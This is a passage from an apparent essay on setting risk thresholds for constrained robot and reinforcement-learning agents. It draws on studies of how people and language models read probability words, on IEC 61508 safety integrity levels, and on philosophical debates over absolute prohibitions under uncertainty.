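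The severity of an event has little effect on the probability people attach to the word "rare". In the health studies, "rare" meant 14 per cent on average for mild events and 10 per cent for severe ones. The risk people will accept varies much more with severity. Someone who would accept a 10 per cent chance of a spilled drink is unlikely to accept a 10 per cent chance of a fire. The designer therefore needs information beyond the word itself to set a threshold that reflects how bad the event is.

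These studies also measure how likely people think an event is when someone calls it "unlikely", whereas a threshold depends on how likely the event can be before the speaker objects. "Never" is even harder to interpret, because in "never touch the stove" it is part of an order, not a description of frequency. FlowingData's *how people interpret probability through words* (2018) notes that "never" and "always" are less vague than words like "usually", but agreement about the frequency a word describes doesn't show how people would set a limit for a robot.

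### Language models as translators

A language model could read the instruction and suggest a threshold. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how 19 models translate 11 expressions into numbers. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and gave "impossible" a number close to 0. But they mostly chose higher numbers than people did, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51 per cent and people put at 37 per cent.

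A model that takes "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than people intend would set too loose a threshold. Petridis and colleagues found that most models still gave "unlikely" and "improbable" too high a probability when they had to explain their answers. Explanations usually made a model's answers more consistent, but they led to errors in GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, which in one case explained "impossible" as a 90 per cent chance.

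Another test measured each model's consistency. The model chose a word for a given number, then gave a number for that word in a separate conversation. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by 4.5 percentage points on average. Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7 points, more than the 25-point average error it would have had by answering 50 every time.

An error of 4.5 percentage points matters little for a weather forecast, but it could turn a safety limit of 0.1 per cent into one of 4.6 per cent. Errors may be smaller near the ends of the scale, but the test was too coarse to show this because the models had to answer in whole percentages, so the strictest limit above zero they could give was 1 per cent.

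A model's own opinions can also affect how it reads someone else's words. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) gave models and people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked for Sonia's estimate, not their own. According to Petridis and colleagues, it found that models chose a higher number when they thought the statement was true, and that this bias was much larger in models than in people. If the same bias affects how models read instructions, a model that thinks a vase is sturdy might underestimate how strict the vase's owner wants to be.

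Designers can calibrate a model's vocabulary when they have suitable data. Duan and colleagues did this for the words models use to express confidence in their own answers. Their method, VOCAL, assigns each expression the number that best predicts whether the answer is correct. For example, if answers that a model qualifies with "probably" are correct 60 per cent of the time, "probably" should get a value near 0.6. But there are no correct answers for checking how much risk an owner tolerates. To find out what an owner means by "be careful", a designer needs a record of the risks that owner has accepted.

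### Asking the speaker

Asking the owner is the most direct way to get that record. Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 groups, most people preferred to receive health risks as numbers, with or without words. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, according to several reviews, each person uses these words fairly consistently, but people differ widely from one another. Other studies it cites found that a person's meaning also depends on the context. Asking each owner a few questions may therefore help more than a better average over all owners.

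The robot should state its interpretation where the owner will see it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports. Some participants saw the official range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could open a table of definitions or hover over the word, and a control group saw only the words. The researchers measured the overlap between each participant's range and the official one. If someone answered 1–15 per cent for "very unlikely", the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53 per cent.

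The average overlap was 66 per cent when the word's meaning was printed beside it in brackets, about a third short of full agreement, and 32 per cent in the control group. The table and the hover text helped much less. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues describe, people opened such a table only about one time in eight.

A useful confirmation would also include exposure, for example "I'll aim for at most one spill in 1,000 cleanings, about one every three years". If the owner objects, the robot can search for a better limit with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the acceptable risk lies between certainty and one in a million. The robot first asks about 1 in 1,000, the middle of the range in powers of ten. If that is too risky, it tries roughly 1 in 32,000, and it keeps halving the range in powers of ten. Five questions narrow the answer to within a factor of about 1.5, provided that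 the owner answers consistently. Owners may not, since few people have much feeling for the difference between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 100,000.

### Learning the limit from behaviour

Instead of asking, the robot could infer the limit from the owner's behaviour. It can learn much more from demonstrations about what is forbidden than about small risks. If the owner never steps on the lava in 100 independent demonstrations, the true probability of doing so could still be as high as 3 per cent.

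Such an inference assumes that the owner behaves optimally. In the lava strip example, an optimal owner with a threshold of 0.18 crosses the lava one time in five. Twenty demonstrations without a crossing would have a probability of 1.2 per cent, so they are strong evidence against this threshold. With a threshold of 0.009, the owner crosses one time in 100. Twenty demonstrations without a crossing then have a probability of 82 per cent, so they barely help to distinguish this threshold from a ban.

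People rarely behave like optimal policies. Someone who would tolerate an occasional step on lava doesn't deliberately step on it in one run out of five to use up the allowance, so demonstrations without violations may only show that the owner is careful or values the key less than the robot does. Violations are also ambiguous, because if the owner spills coffee twice in 100 demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether a 2 per cent risk is acceptable or whether the owner regrets both spills.

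Verdicts on whole runs avoid some of this ambiguity because the owner can reject a run that went wrong. TraCeS learns from such verdicts, but its designer must still set how much risk to tolerate.

### Leaving the choice open

If the right threshold is uncertain, the designer can train one agent for many budgets, as with Sauté RL. The owner can then start with a strict limit and relax it after seeing how the agent behaves. But an agent may do badly outside the range it was trained on, and Sauté RL's range of 5 to 100 did not include zero or budgets close to it.

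When the limit is on an average, two trained policies are enough to meet any limit between their own averages. In the pool example, one policy never breaks the rule and earns 0.80, while another breaks it in 10 per cent of runs and earns 0.84. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between them breaks the rule in 5 per cent of runs and earns 0.82 on average. A biased coin gives any other violation probability between 0 and 10 per cent.

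Mixing two policies gives every point on the straight line between them, so a graph of the best achievable reward at each threshold never lies below the line joining any two of its points. The graph therefore rises at a constant or slowing rate as the threshold grows. Its slope is the Lagrange multiplier, the reward gained per unit of extra permitted cost.

The designer could show this graph to the owner, who may find it easier to choose between visible outcomes than to name an acceptable risk. The graph would be most useful if it bends sharply. If the reward rises quickly up to a violation probability of 0.1 per cent and hardly at all after that, few owners would want a higher threshold. The pool's graph is a straight line up to 50 per cent, so no threshold below that stands out.

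A graph can also mislead if its horizontal axis shows predicted costs, because the judge's false alarms and missed violations distort them. It applies to only one task, so a new floor plan could change it completely. It also shows the owner how much reward each extra violation would bring, which is the exchange rate that a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. But the owner makes that trade only once, and a more valuable key doesn't change the threshold.

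### Borrowing a number from engineering

Engineers have long had to decide how often a dangerous machine may fail. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SIL). Each level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures for systems that must work continuously. For systems that act only occasionally, such as an emergency stop, each level limits the probability of failure each time the system has to act.

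| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Unlike "be careful", these targets specify a unit and a measure of exposure. They are also far stricter than the thresholds in most reinforcement learning experiments. If a robot takes one step per second, a 200-step run lasts one-eighteenth of an hour, so even the loosest hourly target, 10⁻⁵, allows a dangerous failure in only about one run in 1.8 million. A threshold of 0.05 per run is 90,000 times higher.

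A threshold of 0.1 is not comparable to the 0.1 in the last column, because the threshold applies to each run and the column applies to each time a safety device is needed. An emergency stop that fails one time in ten, and is needed once a year, allows one accident every ten years. A robot that runs once a day with a violation probability of 0.1 per run breaks its rule about 36 times a year.

Testing alone can hardly establish such low rates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot stays below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, a tester would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous operation. A thousand robots could log those hours in two weeks, but any change to the policy would require a new test. IEC 61508 applies its failure rates mainly to random hardware faults. For design errors, including those in software, it prescribes development methods instead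 of such tests, but these methods are hard to apply to a neural network that learned its behaviour.

The standard also doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable. An engineer first estimates how often a hazard would arise without protection and establishes how often the resulting accident would be tolerable. If the hazard arises once a year and one accident in 1,000 years is tolerable, the safety system may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The figure of 1,000 years has to come from other people, usually regulators, the company and those exposed to the hazard.

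## Absolute prohibitions under risk

A target of one accident in 1,000 years implies that some accidents are tolerable, and a person who says "never" may reject that. Philosophers call such a person an *absolutist*, someone who holds that certain acts are wrong however much good they would do. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) gives the example of Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish innocent people.

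An absolute prohibition, such as one against punishing the innocent, is clear when the facts are certain. Huemer describes three ways to apply it when they aren't. If any chance that the defendant is innocent rules out a conviction, no court can convict anyone, much as a threshold of zero can keep a robot on its charging station. If only certainty of innocence rules out a conviction, the prohibition almost never applies. The remaining option is a risk threshold t between 0 and 1, where a large enough benefit can justify the act only if the risk is below t. A limit on the violation probability has the same structure, because no reward can justify a policy that exceeds it.

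### Two skiers

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith argue that a risk threshold leads to a paradox. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch summarise Jackson and Smith's main case in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008). A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody knows for sure whether the skier is doing it on purpose. The rule forbids intentionally killing an innocent person, and a skier who causes the avalanche by accident counts as innocent.

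Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and the skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The rule permits the shot. Now add a second skier on another slope, who threatens ten other people and also has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the first. The rule permits each shot, whether or not anyone fires the other. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

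$$1-0.96^2=7.84\%,$$

so the rule forbids shooting both.

Raising the threshold to 8 per cent would allow both shots, but a third skier would bring the risk to 11.5 per cent. Adding enough skiers will push the risk above any threshold below 100 per cent.

Two permitted acts can be harmful together. Huemer imagines a case where cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, so cutting the red wire is right only if nobody cuts the blue one. The two shots don't affect each other in this way, so it is hard to see why two acts that are each right regardless of the other should be wrong together.

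### A limit on each act or on the whole plan

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, considers someone who may not fire a revolver at Mary even after taking two of the six bullets out. The shooter could spread almost the same risk over many guns:

| Guns fired at Mary | Risk per shot | Risk overall |
|---|---|---|
| One with 6 chambers and 4 bullets | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Six with 6 chambers and 1 bullet each | 16.7% | 66.5% |
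| 220 with 200 chambers and 1 bullet each | 0.5% | 66.8% |

A limit of 1 per cent on each shot permits the whole series in the last row, while a limit of 1 per cent on the whole plan forbids all three. To keep a plan of n independent acts within a total risk of t, the risk r of each act must satisfy

$$r\le 1-(1-t)^{1/n}.$$

For 220 shots and a total of 1 per cent, the limit is about 1 in 22,000 per shot.

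The constrained problem limits the whole run, so it excludes the 220 guns. It also avoids the contradiction about the skiers, because it evaluates policies, not the permissibility of single shots. But its answer is strange when an agent must decide about both skiers at once. With a limit of 5 per cent on the violation probability, the agent saves the most people on average by shooting both skiers in 64 per cent of runs and neither in the rest. This is slightly better than always shooting one and sometimes the other, because a run in which both skiers were innocent counts as only one violation. Yet the evidence about the skiers is the same in every run, and if they appeared in separate runs, the agent would shoot both every time.

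A limit on the whole plan's violation probability can also permit the very act that an absolutist most clearly forbids. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes a man, Ronnie, aiming a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing would kill Amber but save many other people. Otherwise, it would only frighten her. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and Ronnie can look at the chamber first. The best plan is then to look, and to fire only if the shot will kill Amber. The probability of killing her is still 1 per cent, the same as if he fired without looking, but he would now kill her knowingly. In the same way, the robot could cross the pool every time it had touched grass, provided that few runs touched grass.

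A limit of 1 per cent on each act, given what the agent knows at the time, would forbid this shot. But it would also give Ronnie a reason not to look. Without looking, the risk is just within the limit, so Ronnie should fire if enough lives are at stake. After looking, Ronnie would never fire, because the shot would either certainly kill Amber or achieve nothing. Barrington accepts this result, although it violates the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if you should do the same thing whatever the answer to a question, you should do it without knowing the answer.

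### Counting the risk already taken

One reply to the skier case is that the threshold applies to sequences of acts as well as single acts, so shooting one skier uses up most of the permitted risk and makes the other shot wrong. Huemer attributes roughly this view to Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008). This removes the contradiction, but ten people die because of a risk the agent took on another slope.

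Huemer tests the view on criminal trials. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and a court convicts only if the chance that the defendant is innocent is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. The 1,026th conviction would take the total risk above 5 per cent, and a million convictions would punish about 50 innocent people. The view would therefore forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large country.

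It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If other people's acts count, every conviction makes the next one harder to justify. If only a person's own acts count, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. A juror who has never convicted anyone could convict at 95 per cent certainty, while one who has already convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need about 99 per cent. The designer of a household robot would have to decide whether a million machines running the same policy count as a single agent or as separate agents.

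An agent that followed this rule would need a memory state that records the risks it has taken, even when nothing went wrong. In a similar proposal by Barrington, the agent calculates the expected seriousness of the violations an act might cause and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit. It chooses the act with the smallest rounded value and uses ordinary costs and benefits to break ties. If the unit is a tenth of a killing, an expected seriousness of 0.04 killings for one skier rounds to 0, while 0.08 for two skiers rounds to 0.1. To stop an agent from splitting one large risk into many small ones, Barrington suggests making the unit smaller once the agent has taken some risk.

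In training, such an agent would receive a penalty for the risk itself. Barrington's example is a painkiller that has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. The agent would be penalised for prescribing it even when the patient survived and the headache went away.

A cost of 1 for each killing and a cost of 0.04 for each shot with a 4 per cent risk of killing have the same average, so the choice between them matters only if the limit applies to every run. If the cost is counted per killing, a limit of 0.05 in every run forbids any risk of killing, because a single killing would exceed it. If the cost is counted by risk, the same limit permits one shot at a skier, forbids the second, and never permits Ronnie to kill Amber knowingly. This last rule is closer to an absolute prohibition than a limit on the average is, but it has the same problem with the courts.

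### A limit for each person

Aboodi and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that each skier is entitled to object to a high risk of being wrongly killed. But each skier's risk is only 4 per cent, and nobody bears the combined risk of 7.84 per cent. If the threshold applies to each person separately, both shots are permissible. So is a criminal justice system that is almost certain to punish some innocent people, provided that no individual's risk is too high.

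The paradox returns when both acts endanger the same person. Two independent risks of 4 per cent give that person a total risk of 7.84 per cent. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer. His more serious objection involves a soldier who can end a just war in three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. The risk threshold in this example is 10 per cent per person.

| Tactic | Highest risk to one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Permitted? |
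|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 | No |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants may all be civilians | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

If only the first and last tactics were available, the soldier would have to destroy a city of a million people to avoid a slightly higher risk to one man.

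Tenenbaum gives an example in which the risk to each person is tiny. If you drive to a shop to buy running shoes, a virus will escape from your car and almost certainly kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion. It would be acceptable to impose a risk that small on one passenger by giving them a lift to the shop, but it doesn't follow that you may make a trip that will almost certainly kill someone.

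A separate limit for each household would still rule out a robot that breaks something every day in homes with a glass table, which a limit on the average over all homes might allow. The designer could add a constraint for each person, and would probably want to keep an overall limit too. The method doesn't help with "no water after grass" unless someone can say whom a violation would wrong.

### Kinds of act

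Tenenbaum rejects the threshold views' shared assumption that risking a death is the same kind of wrong as killing, multiplied by a probability. In Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to intentional acts, and what people can do intentionally depends on what they know. A host who must not serve meat to vegetarians should find out whether a guest is vegetarian, rather than estimate the probability. If the host cannot find out, that duty no longer applies, though related duties may.

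Risky acts then have rules of their own. One rule might forbid endangering a life except for a very significant good, while another allows trivial risks for small goods. Probability still matters, since driving a truck across a field is harder to justify the more likely it is that children are playing there. But probability alone doesn't determine what kind of act someone performs. Tenenbaum imagines being such a mediocre driver and such a terrible shot that his passenger is more likely to die than a person he shoots at from ten metres away. Shooting at someone still counts as endangering them, while offering them a lift doesn't.

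This view does not require adding up probabilities in the skier case. Someone who knows that both skiers are acting deliberately may shoot both. Without that knowledge, the ban on killing applies. But a related problem remains, because a soldier in a long war may know of each target that it is an enemy fighter without knowing that all of them were.

Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it would be permissible. Suppose you sometimes take your dog to work, where a colleague you don't know has a severe allergy to dogs. The colleague is in danger only if the lift breaks down with both of you and the dog inside. If the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 per ride, 500 rides a year carry a risk of 0.5 per cent. If you become the lift operator and make 50,000 rides a year, the risk is 39 per cent. You could call an accident a tragic coincidence if you rode only occasionally,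 but not if you were the operator. As the operator, you would have adopted a policy of bringing the dog, which is a different act from taking it on a single ride. Similarly, a criminal justice system differs in kind from a single trial, so different rules can apply to it.

An agent that followed this account would have to classify its acts and plans, and judge when it knows enough. Tenenbaum's llama example shows why that judgement is difficult. A llama's owner knows that it doesn't spit, and so may charge a child to pet it. If the owner then learns that llama saliva would leave this child in agony for life, the same evidence may no longer amount to knowledge. A program could imitate this by requiring more certainty when more is at stake, but it would then behave like one that weighs probability against harm. Tenenbaum allows that some formula might match all of a deontologist's verdicts,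 and denies only that it would explain them. A designer who needs only the right behaviour might be satisfied with the formula.

A rule could also concern only what the agent intends. Under the *doctrine of double effect*, it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect. This seems to allow a threshold of zero, since people may know their own intentions even when they can't be sure of the results of their actions. Jackson and Smith reply that people can be wrong about their intentions too.

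Huemer objects that uncertainty about the victims remains. A pilot bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot then argues that harming innocent people was not the aim, because the plan would have worked equally well if all the inhabitants had been soldiers. To condemn the pilot, the rule must also cover people whom the pilot has good reason to think innocent. The rule must then specify how probable their innocence must be, which is the original question. A rule about intentions could also permit a robot to do too much. A robot told never to break a vase might sweep everything off a table to clean it, foreseeing that the vase would break but not aiming to break it.

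### Where to draw the line

Even if a threshold avoided these problems, someone would still have to choose its value. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise should be fine if a 28 per cent chance is strictly forbidden, and offers an argument for a threshold of 50 per cent in the simplest case.

Suppose you might have promised to help a friend paint a house, but you would rather watch a game. If you made no promise, painting is worth 5 to you and watching the game is worth 20. If you did promise, painting is worth +∞ because it fulfils an absolute duty, and watching the game is worth −∞ because it violates that duty. Let p be the probability that you promised. The table shows the probability that each choice's outcome is worth at least a given amount.

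| Choice | At least 5 | At least 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 1 | p | p |
| Game | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0 |

If p is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given value, and more likely to reach some. Painting therefore *stochastically dominates* the game, and there seems to be no reason to choose the game. If p is below 0.5, painting does not dominate.

The result depends on treating a fulfilled duty as infinitely good. If painting were worth only 5 even when you had promised to do it, it could never reach 20, so it wouldn't dominate the game at any p below 1. A threshold of 50 per cent is also far too high for most safety rules, since it would let other considerations outweigh a 49 per cent chance of killing someone.

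Whether a risk is small enough to ignore can also depend on how someone describes the outcomes. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) imagines ten million identical painkillers, one of them poisoned. If the agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in 5 million, it may give a friend a pill for a headache. If ten of the pills are poisoned and "the friend is poisoned" counts as a single outcome, its probability is 1 in a million and the agent must take it into account. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million and the agent may ignore all ten. Smith proposes ignoring risks according to how abnormal the outcome would be, instead of how improbable. The violation probability in a constrained problem avoids this difficulty because it combines all the ways of breaking the rule.

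### A finite price

Huemer's own answer is to give up absolute prohibitions. If an act that is sure to violate a prohibition has a finite weight W against it, an act that violates it with probability p has a weight of p × W against it. Suppose killing an innocent person weighs as much as failing to prevent 100 deaths. Shooting a skier who has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent then weighs as much as failing to prevent 4 deaths. The shot would prevent 10, so it is permissible. Shooting two such skiers weighs as much as failing to prevent 8 deaths and would prevent 20, so it is permissible too. The paradox disappears because the weights against the two shots add up, and so do the deaths they prevent.

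On this view, a speaker who says "never" but still lets the robot work should have meant "only for something enormously important". The designer would express this as a large fixed penalty instead of a threshold. Huemer points out that justice and individual rights can be given enough weight that they give way only in extreme circumstances, and he sees no clear evidence for anything stricter.

Absolutists object that any finite weight against killing can be outweighed. With a weight of 100, the agent should deliberately kill a person it knows to be innocent to prevent 101 deaths. No finite weight can represent the view of someone who would refuse regardless of how many deaths the killing would prevent.

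Barrington adds a practical reason to refuse that holds even if absolutism is false. If an agent concludes that it should kill millions of people, either the conclusion is correct or the agent's goals or calculations are wrong. Suppose the chance of reaching this conclusion correctly is 1 in a billion and the chance of reaching it through an error is 1 in 10,000. An agent that reaches it is then 100,000 times as likely to be mistaken as correct. A finite penalty offers little protection here, because a mistaken agent can overestimate the benefit by any amount. But the argument is strongest for extreme acts, and it doesn't determine how much ordinary risk to accept.

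*Absolutism and its Limits* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, 2023) considers a compromise that caps the total value of trivial goods. Suppose all the headaches in the world together count for at most a thousandth of a life. Curing any number of headaches could then never justify a risk of death above 1 in 1,000, but curing one could still justify a short drive to the pharmacy. The risk threshold follows from the cap instead of being chosen separately. In HazardWorld's grid, where the ball, box and key are worth 6 together, a fixed penalty of 600 per violation would have a similar effect, because no reward could make up for a violation probability above 1 per cent.

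A cap on trivial goods doesn't settle the skier case, because ten lives are not trivial. Someone might be willing to shoot a skier who has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, but never one known to be innocent, however many lives were at stake. That person still has to say at what probability of innocence, between 4 and 100 per cent, the prohibition begins.
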